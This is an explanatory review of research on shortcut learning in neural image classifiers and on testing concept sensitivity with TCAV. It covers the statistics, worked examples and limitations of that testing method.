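*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for this loss of signal. The researchers brightened every picture of a dog and darkened every picture of a cat. Their network classified new pictures perfectly if they were altered in the same way, but failed completely on ordinary ones. Because brightness was right every time, the network had no exceptions to learn from. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proved, for a simplified network with two interacting cues, that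 strengthening the dominant cue weakens the trained network's response to the other. In a small demonstration, shifting the data points slightly made it possible to separate two classes with a straight line. A network that had used both coordinates then used only one, even with longer training.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that the word "strong" runs together. A cue's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. To vary them independently, they generated artificial data:

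1. Pick a label, +1 or −1.
2. Draw two numbers that tend to have the same sign as the label. The sign of the core cue *z*c matches the label 90 percent of the time, and the sign of the shortcut cue *z*s matches it equally often or less often.
3. Combine them into a list of 100 numbers, *x* = *α*s*z*s*w*s + *α*c*z*c*w*c, where each *w* is a random direction and each *α* sets a cue's availability.
4. Train a network on 3,200 such lists, then test it on a grid of 900 combinations of *z*s and *z*c, including many in which the two cues disagree.

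If *ŷ* is the network's answer (+1 or −1), its reliance on the shortcut is

|average of *ŷ* · sign(*z*s)| − |average of *ŷ* · sign(*z*c)|.

A network's reliance on the shortcut equals 1 if it uses only the shortcut and −1 if it uses only the core cue. The best possible classifier also uses the shortcut to some extent, so Hermann and colleagues subtract that classifier's reliance from the network's and call the difference the shortcut bias.

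When the cues were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they favoured the more available cue even when it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. Networks without a non-linear function between layers showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of non-linear units was enough to produce it.

A theoretical analysis of very wide two-layer networks supports this. Availability makes no difference in a linear network, but a non-linear network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product *a* · *μ*, where *a* is the cue's availability and *μ* is how far the class averages lie from zero, which increases with predictivity. For cues that are right 90 and 98 percent of the time, *μ* is 1.28 and 2.05, so the network would favour the less predictive cue once it was about 1.6 times as available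 as the other. This figure is only a rough guide, because the proof approximates the network's behaviour and assumes that examples of a class vary little. It shows which cue the network prefers but does not give a realistic estimate of how strong the preference is.

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) call the assumption of little variation risky because real examples of a class vary widely. They find that linear networks also favour shortcuts when most training examples carry the misleading cue. These networks learn the common cue faster and still give it more influence at the end of training, but the extra influence vanishes as the variation within each group shrinks to zero. This is compatible with the result from Hermann and colleagues, who measure how far a network departs from the best classifier for its data, because Lim and colleagues show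 that the best linear fit to imbalanced data itself relies on the common cue.

Hermann and colleagues also tested images. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class, a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable cue. This may partly explain why backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, are common shortcuts. In the Waterbirds images, which show birds against land or water, they kept the bird 99 percent predictive of the class and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in the "wrong" scenery fell far more than it would have for a statistically optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background or removing the background's colour made networks rely more on the bird. These changes also affected a ResNet-50 pretrained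 on ImageNet, though pretraining helped.

A second test, on photographs of celebrities, is less convincing. The core label was "attractive" and the supposed shortcut was smiling, but smiling may well have influenced the people who judged attractiveness.

### Cues that predict equally well

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images of simple figures whose colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together, so a network could learn the three classes from any one of these cues alone. They then tested the networks on figures that mixed the cues, such as one with the colour of the first class and the shape of the second.

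A fully connected network, a small ResNet and a vision transformer all relied on colour almost every time. The ResNet also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. Ten runs with different starting weights gave much the same result. When colour no longer predicted the class, the networks relied on size. With photographs of faces, they relied on ethnicity more than gender, and on gender more than age. None of the three fully explained their accuracy, so they probably also used an unlabelled cue.

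To explain this, Scimeca and colleagues examined the loss surface, on which each point is a possible setting of the network's weights and its height is the loss. Many points have almost no loss on the training images, some because the network uses colour and others because it uses orientation. The researchers trained networks to use each cue, shifted their weights by a random amount, and retrained them on images in which all the cues indicated the same label. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large shifts, while those that had used another cue switched to colour more often as the shifts grew. The surface was also flatter around the colour solutions. Along a path of almost zero loss from a colour solution to an orientation solution, the network kept using colour until near the end.

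These results suggest that colour solutions fill much more of the space, so training from a random start is more likely to reach one. The evidence is indirect because the researchers explored only the areas around a few solutions and could not measure the whole space.

They attribute the difference in abundance to complexity, since theory suggests that random weights are far more likely to produce simple functions than complex ones. As a rough measure of complexity, they looked for the smallest ResNet that could learn each cue. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This order matches the ResNet's order of preference. The explanation is slightly circular, because a cue that a small ResNet can learn is by definition easy for a ResNet, but the other two designs also preferred colour.

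### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules, and researchers have often credited it with preventing overfitting. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed that it can also keep networks from using better information. They measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. If one class has positive values and the other negative values, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate across five bands of values, the boundary needs four.

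Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one simple feature and many banded ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling the simple feature's values among the examples reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the banded features at once did not affect it. This happened even with 249 banded features and one simple one. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the banded ones and classified perfectly, so they had been able to learn them.

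The networks preferred the simple feature even when it was less accurate. In one experiment, it was right 95 percent of the time and every banded feature was always right. The networks still used only the simple feature and reached about 95 percent accuracy on new data. Their training accuracy was between 98 and 100 percent, so they had presumably memorised many of the exceptions, as in the two-cue example.

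Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten zero above every photograph of a car and a handwritten one above every photograph of a truck. Four standard convolutional networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them reached 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports a similar preference with ten digits and ten kinds of object. However, few natural photographs contain a cue as easy as a clean digit that always matches the label.

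"Simple" in these experiments means simple for a network, which may differ from what people find easy to see. A wheel covers few pixels and looks different from different angles, so it may often be less available than the road beneath it. But an object part can be the most available cue, as the flamingo's beak may have been for BagNets. Simplicity bias is a reason to doubt that a network must learn the parts people use, but it doesn't prevent a network from learning them.

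### Architecture and learning rate

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, tested how much different architectures rely on a shortcut. They added a white square, 4 pixels across, to every training image, in a different place for each class, and then compared accuracy on test images with and without the square. Vision transformers lost the most accuracy without it, convolutional networks lost the least, and fully connected networks came in between. Longer training and higher learning rates, which make each training step larger, both increased dependence on the square.

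The ranking may be partly due to the planted cue being a location, which convolutional filters are poorly suited to use, as the stars and moons example showed. A short follow-up, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (Suhail, Goel and Sethi, 2026), added shortcuts based on brightness and again found transformers the most susceptible, especially those without built-in information about position. Both studies are small. The 2025 experiments used four datasets of tiny images (handwritten digits, house numbers, clothing and the ten classes of CIFAR-10), and Suhail and Sethi leave larger models and natural shortcuts to future work.

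Larger models can reverse the ranking. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) took models pretrained on either a 1.3-million-image or a 12.8-million-image version of ImageNet and fine-tuned them on Waterbirds. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and scenery.

| Model (millions of parameters) | Pretrained on 1.3 million images | Pretrained on 12.8 million images |
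|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (5.6) | 41.8 | 71.7 |
| Vision transformer (21.8) | 46.7 | 85.5 |
| Vision transformer (86.1) | 44.6 | 89.3 |
| Convolutional network (23.5) | 63.5 | 75.1 |
| Convolutional network (42.5) | 64.9 | 77.5 |
| Convolutional network (211) | 60.3 | 80.5 |

The transformers pretrained on less data did much worse than the convolutional networks, in line with Suhail and Sethi's ranking. The two larger transformers did better than all the convolutional networks when pretrained on more data. The training procedure also altered the images differently for the two groups of transformers, so the amount of data may not explain the whole improvement.

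The finding on learning rates doesn't generalise either. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that high learning rates reduced reliance on shortcuts across several architectures, including a transformer. Their explanation is that large steps quickly make a network very confident, so the images that contradict the shortcut produce very large losses. In the two-cue example, the exceptions account for 71 percent of the loss when the network gives a probability of 0.9 to the class indicated by the easy cue, and more than 99 percent when it gives a probability of 0.999.

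This mechanism requires some training images that contradict the shortcut. In Barsbey and colleagues' artificial datasets, between 2.5 and 10 percent of the training images did, whereas Suhail and Sethi's white square always indicated the correct class. That difference probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies.

The method used to update the weights also affects the order in which a network learns. In simplified linear networks, ordinary gradient descent learns patterns one after another, strongest first. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), an idealised version of the newer optimiser Muon learns them all at the same speed. This removes one kind of simplicity bias but doesn't necessarily reduce shortcut use, because faster learning may also lead the network to learn more spurious features.

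### More data and larger models

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when more data should help. They treat learning as compression, in which a network favours the rule with the lowest total cost:

cost = bits needed to describe the rule + *N* × average bits needed to correct its predictions,

where *N* is the number of training images. A simple rule has the advantage when *N* is small, and a more accurate one when *N* is large. In the two-cue example, the easy cue leaves 0.47 bits to correct per image and the hard cue leaves 0.14. If the rule for the hard cue took 100,000 more bits to describe, it would become the cheaper one after about 305,000 images.

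But if the easy cue is always right, the hard cue does not improve prediction on any image, and no amount of data from the same source will make it worth learning. More data can also do harm by making cues specific to that source worth learning. Marty and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits that carried a misleading colour and a small watermark. To use the watermarks, a network had to memorise many patterns specific to the images' supposed sources. The theory predicts that networks will switch from colour to the digit's shape as data increase, then start using the watermarks if these improve prediction further. Trained networks followed this sequence.

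Making a model larger has mixed effects. Ghosal and colleagues found that size helped after pretraining on the larger dataset but made little consistent difference after pretraining on the smaller one. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that ordinary classifiers make poor use of extra capacity when conditions change. Generative classifiers learn what the images of each class look like, instead of only how to separate the classes. Making them larger improved their results on satellite photographs, but a larger one did worse on images of tissue from new hospitals.

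Pretraining on large collections doesn't remove the preference. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid a texture over CIFAR-10 photographs and varied how often it matched the object's class. They trained simple classifiers on the outputs of fixed image models, including DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, and tested them on images in which the texture and the object indicated different classes. When the texture had matched only as often as chance during training, the classifiers named the object in 57 percent of these images, averaged over the models. This fell to 45 percent when the texture had matched three quarters of the time, and to 11 percent when it had always matched. The image models never changed, so the drop depends on what the added classifiers learned to use.

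Park and colleagues also trained two convolutional networks from scratch. When the texture matched the correct label 75 percent of the time, the networks followed the texture in 75 percent of the conflicting images and the object in only 9 percent, even though the object always matched the label. They had learned little about the objects, naming only 31 percent correctly even when the texture was uninformative. After only one more pass through training images with a highly predictive texture, the same networks named the object in 5 percent of the conflicting images and followed the texture in 83 percent.

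## How can one test whether a concept matters to a classifier?

Researchers who plant a cue in the training images know what to remove when they test for it. Testing a finished network for a suspected cue is harder. Editing the stripes off a zebra takes work for every picture, and a concept such as a person's gender isn't confined to one group of pixels. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues proposed testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that uses the network's activations without editing the pictures. The user supplies example pictures of a concept, which need not be one of the network's labels, and doesn't have to retrain the network.

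### From example pictures to a score

To test whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, a researcher goes through these steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Choose a layer, run both sets through the network, and record the layer's activations. In a layer with *m* units, each picture becomes a point in a space of *m* dimensions.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the striped points from the random ones. Its boundary is a flat surface.
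4. Take the direction at right angles to that surface, pointing towards the striped side. This is the concept activation vector (CAV).
5. For each zebra photograph, calculate whether the zebra score rises or falls when the activations move a tiny step along the CAV.
6. Count the share of zebra photographs for which it rises. This is the TCAV score.

Write *f*(*x*) for the layer's activations on image *x*, *h* for the function by which the rest of the network turns them into a zebra score, and *v* for the CAV, scaled to a length of 1. Step 5 calculates a directional derivative, which Kim and colleagues call the image's sensitivity to the concept:

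*S*(*x*) = limit of [*h*(*f*(*x*) + *εv*) − *h*(*f*(*x*))] / *ε* as *ε* approaches 0 = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

The gradient ∇*h* lists how fast the zebra score changes with each unit's activation. The dot means that each entry is multiplied by the matching entry of *v* and the products are added up. As Li explains in *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter on the method, the result is positive when the angle between the gradient and the CAV is less than 90 degrees. Step 6 then gives

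TCAV score = (number of zebra photographs with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs).

A score of 0.8 means that a small move towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 80 percent of the zebra photographs. It doesn't measure how much the zebra score rises, so it doesn't show that stripes account for 80 percent of the prediction. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, interpret values near 1 as a mostly positive influence, values near 0.5 as neutral and values near 0 as mostly negative.

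They also point out that the accuracy of the linear classifier in step 3 indicates whether the concept can be decoded from the layer, while the derivative in step 5 indicates whether the prediction depends on it. The derivative measures this dependence only for very small changes to the activations that real photographs produce. An earlier draft, *TCAV* (Kim, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), added the whole CAV to the activations and counted how often the probability of the class rose. The researchers called this a bit ad hoc, since the vector's length can depend on how they fitted the linear classifier.

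### A calculation with two units

Suppose the layer has only two units, with activations *a* and *b*. The striped pictures cluster around (4, 5) and the random pictures around (1, 1). If both clusters are round and equally large, the best boundary crosses the line between their centres at a right angle, so the CAV points along (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives *v* = (0.6, 0.8).

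Suppose also that the rest of the network computes the zebra score as 6*b* − *a*². The gradient is then (−2*a*, 6), and the sensitivity is 0.6 × (−2*a*) + 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 − 1.2*a*.

| Zebra photograph | Activations (*a*, *b*) | Zebra score | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | 17 | (−2, 6) | 3.6 |
| B | (2, 4) | 20 | (−4, 6) | 2.4 |
| C | (3, 4) | 15 | (−6, 6) | 1.2 |
| D | (5, 6) | 11 | (−10, 6) | −1.2 |

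Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Moving the activations by 0.1 along the CAV confirms the signs, raising the zebra score of photograph A from 17 to about 17.36 and lowering that of photograph D from 11 to about 10.88.

The squared term is essential to the example. If the zebra score were a weighted sum such as 6*b* − *a*, the gradient would be (−1, 6) for every photograph, every sensitivity would be 4.2, and the TCAV score would be 1. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves that the score can only be 0 or 1 wherever the rest of the network computes a weighted sum, as is the case at the last layer before the class scores in common networks such as ResNet and Inception. A score of 1 at that layer is therefore not evidence that the photographs have anything in common, because the sensitivity would be the same for any photograph.

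### What the direction contains

A CAV captures whatever separates the example pictures from the random ones, which may be more than the user had in mind. The 2017 draft describes several checks. The researchers tested the linear classifiers on pictures not used to fit them, and found that colours were easy to decode at every layer, but objects and people only in the higher ones. They also sorted photographs by how closely their activations aligned with a CAV. The corgi pictures closest to "striped" contained striped things, such as a tube or vertical blinds in the background.

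Finally, Kim and colleagues used activation maximisation to generate images that activate a whole direction instead of a single unit. The CAV for knitted textures produced recognisable knitting. The CAV for zebras also produced textures that suggested water, trees and grass, which they attribute to the backgrounds of zebra photographs, so that direction does not represent zebras alone.

### Ruling out chance

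Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even if both are random. In a layer with thousands of units, a random direction is almost never exactly perpendicular to the gradient of the zebra score, so a step along it will usually change the score a little, and perhaps in the same way for most zebras. A single high TCAV score is therefore weak evidence that the concept matters to the classifier.

Kim and colleagues deal with this by fitting the CAV many times, typically 500, using the same striped pictures but a new random set each time. Each run gives a new CAV and a new score. If the direction reflects stripes, the scores should be similar across runs, whereas a meaningless direction may give 0.9 with one random set and 0.2 with the next.

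They then apply a t-test to the scores. Such a test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, and here that the scores average 0.5. That is the natural value for meaningless directions. Swapping two random sets reverses the CAV, which turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3, so over many random pairs the scores average out at 0.5. The test statistic is

*t* = (average score − 0.5) / (*s* / √*n*),

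where *n* is the number of runs and *s* is the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.3, the denominator is about 0.013. An average score of 0.8 then gives a *t* of about 22, and an average of 0.51 gives about 0.75.

The p-value is the probability of a *t* at least this far from zero if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test were true. It is practically zero for the average of 0.8 and about 0.46 for the average of 0.51. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. The test is two-sided, meaning that it counts deviations in both directions, because a score far below 0.5 means that the concept counts against the class.

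A p-value of 0.01 means that the data would be unusual if all the assumptions held, including the null hypothesis, and any of those assumptions might be the false one. People often misread it as a 1 percent chance that the null hypothesis is true, an error that Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) warn against in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. A large p-value doesn't establish that a concept is irrelevant, since the same data may fit many other hypotheses just as well.

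Testing many concepts also increases the chance of a false alarm. Jafari and Ansari-Pour (2018), in *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?*, calculate that 20 independent tests with a cut-off of 0.05 have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 for 20 tests. Kim and colleagues divided their cut-off by two, although they examined many more than two concepts.

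Other versions compare the concept's scores with scores from sets of random pictures treated as a concept. The 2017 draft did this with 50 to 100 CAVs for each concept, and the comparison ruled out "lace-like", which had at first seemed relevant to zebras. Li recommends using at least ten random sets. Researchers now often use far fewer than 500 runs; Aslam and colleagues use 30. More runs make the average steadier, and *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) finds that its variance falls in proportion to their number, but a steady score can still be misleading.

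### Setting one concept against another

A researcher can compare striped pictures with dotted ones instead of random ones. The linear classifier then separates the two concepts, and the direction at right angles to its boundary is a relative CAV. With more than two concepts, the researcher compares each concept's pictures with those of all the others combined. Relative CAVs are useful for related concepts, such as black and brown hair, whose ordinary CAVs may point in similar directions.

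A relative score compares two concepts, so a high one supports the claim that stripes matter more than dots without establishing that stripes raise the zebra score at all. Suppose the researcher obtains each CAV by subtracting one cluster's centre from another's, as in the two-unit example. Before any scaling, the relative CAV is then the ordinary CAV for stripes minus the ordinary CAV for dots, because the centre of the random pictures cancels out. The relative sensitivity is likewise the difference between the two ordinary sensitivities. It is positive if stripes raise the zebra score more than dots do, but also if both lower it and dots lower it more.

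Swapping the two concepts reverses the direction, so their scores add up to 1 as long as no sensitivity is exactly zero. For example, a tutorial for Captum, a software library for interpreting networks, compares 120 striped pictures with 120 random ones, using 50 zebra photographs, three layers of GoogLeNet and a gradient averaged over several points. The striped set scored 0.98 or 1 each time, and the random set scored 0.02 or 0.

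### What the test found

Kim and colleagues tested GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) and its successor, Inception V3. Some results were expected, such as the importance of "striped" for zebras and "red" for fire engines. The networks had not been trained to recognise gender or race, but "female" was highly relevant to aprons and race was relevant to ping-pong balls. The ping-pong result quantified a remark by Stock and Cisse. For dumbbells, "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested, as the generated pictures of arms holding dumbbells had suggested. That test used only 30 pictures of each concept.

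The 2017 draft reports more associations, found in GoogLeNet using the older counting method. Yellow mattered more than other colours for cabs, red mattered for cucumbers, and the concept "baby" mattered for school buses. Kim and colleagues looked at the training photographs and found tomatoes and carrots next to the cucumbers, and young children in or in front of the buses. These are plausible explanations, but the researchers did not test them by removing the tomatoes or the children.

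None of the concepts the researchers chose to test is a part of the object in question, but the same procedure would work for "wheel" and "car" with a set of wheel pictures.

The significance test also ruled out "dotted", which scored high for zebras in some layers but not consistently across random sets. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important. Li describes a smaller example with Inception V3, using ten random sets of 50 pictures each. "Dotted" failed again, while "striped" and "zigzagged" both passed. Zebras are not zigzagged, so "zigzagged" may have passed only because zigzags resemble stripes. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) find in *ICON decomposition* that CAVs can flag concepts a network never learned if those concepts occur together with others in the test images.

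### Captions with a known answer

With ordinary photographs, nobody knows for certain which cues a network uses, so agreement with common sense is only a weak check on the method. Kim and colleagues therefore built a case in which they could approximate the right answer:

1. Take photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and write a caption into each picture.
2. Make the captions unreliable to a chosen degree. At a noise level of 30 percent, each caption has a 30 percent chance of being replaced by a random word.
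3. Train four networks, each with a different level of noise.
4. Test each network on pictures without captions. If accuracy stays high, the network can recognise the object. If it collapses, the network was relying on the caption.
5. Compare these results with the TCAV scores for two concepts, the picture and the caption. To obtain caption examples, keep the caption and shuffle all the other pixels.

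The networks recognised cabs without captions at every noise level, and the TCAV score for the picture was always high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture were both lower when the training captions were reliable, and rose together as the captions became noisier. One would expect this if a reliable caption is an easier cue than the look of a cucumber.

The agreement between the scores and the accuracy test is good evidence that the scores reflect what a network uses, at least for two concepts as different as a photograph and a printed word. But the accuracy test shows what a network uses only approximately, because a network that recognises cabs without captions may still use captions when they are present.

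The researchers also used these networks to test whether people could get the same information from saliency maps. Fifty people looked at images alongside saliency maps made by two different methods, then rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important concept 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The comparison is a little uneven because they did not have to interpret any TCAV scores. Still, the result is evidence against using a few highlighted images to judge which cue a network relies on.

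### Signs of eye disease

A medical example shows how an expert might use the method. Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe), partly by looking for particular signs on the retina. Kim and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts the grade is sensitive to the same signs.

For grade 4, the signs that doctors use scored high and the others scored low. For grade 1, however, the network was also sensitive to a type of aneurysm that indicates a more severe grade. This fits the network's errors, since it often graded mild cases as moderate. A doctor who saw the result wanted to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight. The errors provide some independent support because they came from the predictions, not the CAVs. A stronger test would be to reduce the network's sensitivity to the aneurysms and see whether the errors disappeared.

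### The method in multimodal models

In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply the same steps to models that take in pictures and text and answer in words. They use a CLIP-type model to rate how well every picture in a collection matches a word, instead of collecting pictures for each concept. The CAV is the direction that best predicts those ratings from the activations. They use the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant" in place of a class score. They average the sensitivities instead of counting signs, repeat the procedure on resampled pictures, and run a t-test against zero. This makes it practical to test the 20,000 most common English words at once. With a Bonferroni correction for that many tests, the p-value must be below 0.0000025.

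Janizek and colleagues checked the method on drawings of simple shapes. They trained copies of a multimodal model, OpenFlamingo-4B, on drawings in which features such as colour or outline predicted the label to varying degrees. They then measured how much each model's answers changed when they altered the feature itself. The method's sensitivities had a correlation above 0.6 with these measured effects for six of eight pairs of features. The method failed for the other two pairs, which concerned position (left or right, top or bottom).

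In a further experiment, one feature was evidence against the label in the training pictures but appeared with it in the test pictures. The method found the true direction of the feature's effect in 92 percent of cases. An approach that only correlated features with the model's answers was right in 18 percent, presumably because it picked up the pattern in the test pictures instead of the rule the model had learned. Janizek and colleagues did not know the true effects for photographs of skin lesions, so they treated the highest-ranking concepts as hypotheses and tested them by editing the images.

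## What does a statistically significant concept score fail to show?

A significant TCAV result means that a concept's average score over many sets of random pictures is further from 0.5 than the choice of random pictures would explain. This alone doesn't show that the effect is large, or that the direction in the network represents the concept it is named after.

### A small effect and many runs

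Suppose the scores for "striped" average 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 50 zebra photographs, that average means a small step along the CAV raises the zebra score for 26 of them, one more than half. The table shows the results of a t-test against 0.5 for three numbers of runs.

| Runs | *t* | p-value | 95 percent confidence interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.45 to 0.59 |
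| 100 | 2.0 | 0.048 | 0.500 to 0.540 |
| 500 | 4.5 | 0.00001 | 0.511 to 0.529 |

The effect is the same in every row. Because *t* grows with the square root of the number of runs, enough runs will make any average other than exactly 0.5 significant. The p-value therefore can't rank concepts by importance. The confidence interval is more informative. After 500 runs, it shows that the average is reliably above 0.5 but very close to it.

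The TCAV score is an incomplete measure of a concept's average effect because it counts only the signs of the sensitivities. It would be 1 even if the concept raised the zebra score of every zebra image by just a millionth. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that one could also use the size of the sensitivities, as Janizek and colleagues do by averaging them.

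### What the runs sample

In the repeated runs that Kim and colleagues recommend, only the random pictures change. More runs therefore don't show whether a different set of striped pictures, or a second network trained from other starting weights, would produce the same result.

The runs may not be independent either. Drawing 500 sets of 50 random pictures with no overlap would take 25,000 pictures. If the researcher draws them from a pool of 1,000, each picture appears in about 25 sets, and the formula for *t* does not account for the possibility that the pool itself is unusual.

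The null value of 0.5 is also questionable. The argument for it relies on swapping two random sets, and assumes that both come from the same source and are the same size. Concept pictures often come from a different source, such as a collection of texture close-ups. The CAV may then partly reflect the difference between close-ups and ordinary photographs, and that direction need not score 0.5 on average. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the average score of random CAVs in each layer as the null value. This is safer than assuming 0.5, but it doesn't correct for the close-ups, because random CAVs compare photographs with photographs. Unrelated concepts from the same collection of close-ups would be a better control.

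The choice of null can reverse the result. Suppose 500 random CAVs also average 0.50, but with a standard deviation of 0.30. Comparing the two averages gives *t* = 0.02 / √(0.10²/500 + 0.30²/500), or about 1.4, which is not significant. If the random CAVs averaged 0.55 instead, *t* would be about −2.1, and stripes would seem to be evidence against the zebra class.

Kim and colleagues corrected their significance cut-off for two tests, which is enough if a researcher chose two hypotheses in advance but not if they searched through a long list. Testing six classes against 16 concepts, the number in one of Nicolson and colleagues' experiments, takes 96 tests in every layer. With a cut-off of 0.025 and no real effects, about 2.4 of these tests would be significant by chance. A Bonferroni correction for 96 tests lowers the cut-off to about 0.0005. The average score of 0.52 over 500 runs has a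 far smaller p-value and would still be significant, so a stricter cut-off does not remove negligible effects.

### Why more random pictures may not steady the score

The simplest way to obtain a CAV is to subtract the random pictures' average activations from the concept pictures'. Only the random pictures change between runs, so with *N* independent random pictures, the CAV's variance is proportional to 1/*N*. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) prove that the variance falls at the same rate for the linear classifiers that researchers use more often, given some technical assumptions and a large *N*. Ten times as many random pictures would then reduce the variance of the CAV, and of any single photograph's sensitivity, to a tenth.

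The theory assumes that the classifier finds its best possible boundary, and this assumption matters in practice. For one layer of a ResNet50, the curve that Wenkmann and Garreau fitted to their results falls by about 95 percent as the number of random pictures rises from 10 to 290 when they subtract averages. It falls by only 37 percent with the original TCAV software's default type of classifier. Randomness in the fitting procedure may explain the smaller fall.

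Using more random pictures may not reduce the variance of the TCAV score at all, because some photographs have a sensitivity close to zero. For example, a set of 100 zebra photographs might include 60 with clearly positive sensitivities, 20 with clearly negative ones and 20 with sensitivities near zero. A tiny change in the CAV can reverse the sign for those last 20. Since all the photographs in a run share the same CAV, the 20 may change sign together, so that the score is 0.6 in one run and 0.8 in the next. More random pictures make the CAV vary less between runs, but a sensitivity that converges to exactly zero as pictures are added is still positive about half the time.

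The sign of a sensitivity that is close to zero, but not exactly zero, does eventually settle as the number of random pictures, *N*, grows. If the true value is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 1/√*N*, the sign is right 54 percent of the time with 100 random pictures and 84 percent with 10,000. Wenkmann and Garreau offer the borderline photographs as an intuitive explanation, not a proof, and their experiments stop at about 300 random pictures, so the score might still become steadier with far more.

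One recommendation is to divide the available random images among several runs of modest size and average the scores. With the Captum software, doubling the number of runs halved the variance and took about 1.5 times as long. Using more random images in each run, rather than more runs, is better for someone who needs a stable concept activation vector (CAV), for example to alter a network's activations. Averaging can't correct an error that all the runs share, such as a CAV that represents something other than the intended concept.

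### Layers that disagree

To study shared errors, Nicolson and colleagues generated Elements, a dataset of images that each contain several small shapes. They control each shape's colour, texture, size, brightness and position, and decide which combination defines a class.

In one network trained on Elements, linear classifiers could decode the shapes in every layer with more than 93 percent accuracy. But the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, "striped" seemed to have a positive influence on both tigers and leopards in a late layer, but earlier layers showed no such influence. The "striped" classifiers were more than 96 percent accurate in every layer tested, so poor decoding doesn't explain the difference.

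CAVs from two layers would have the same effect if *f*(*a* + *v*₁) = *f*(*a*) + *v*₂ for every image, where *a* is the earlier layer's activations, *f* is the computation between the layers, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the two CAVs. This is possible if *f* is linear. But if *f* turns negative numbers into zero and *v*₁ adds 1, the result rises by 1 when the activation is 2 and stays at zero when it is −3, so no single *v*₂ can match both. Nicolson and colleagues prove that, for a smooth *f*, the condition holds only if *f* is linear apart from a part that repeats exactly with every step of *v*₁, which is unlikely in a trained network.

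The layers rarely split evenly, though. Each pair of class and concept received a score from 0, if the layers split evenly around the null value, to 1, if all fell on the same side. The ResNet-50 averaged 0.87. Only 2.1 percent of its pairs scored 0, but 14 percent scored 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers fell on the opposite side from the majority.

Nicolson and colleagues suspect that CAVs from different layers capture different components of a concept. If so, conflicting scores from those layers could all be correct. They recommend testing several layers, which guards against relying on one unrepresentative layer but multiplies the number of tests that need correction for multiple comparisons.

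### Concepts that share a direction

Two concepts that usually occur together can have similar CAVs. Nicolson and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. They trained networks on three versions of Elements. When colour and shape were unrelated, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the similarity was slightly positive. When all triangles were red and nothing else was, the two CAVs were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for a single concept. The CAVs for mutually exclusive colours often had negative similarity, so the CAV for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green".

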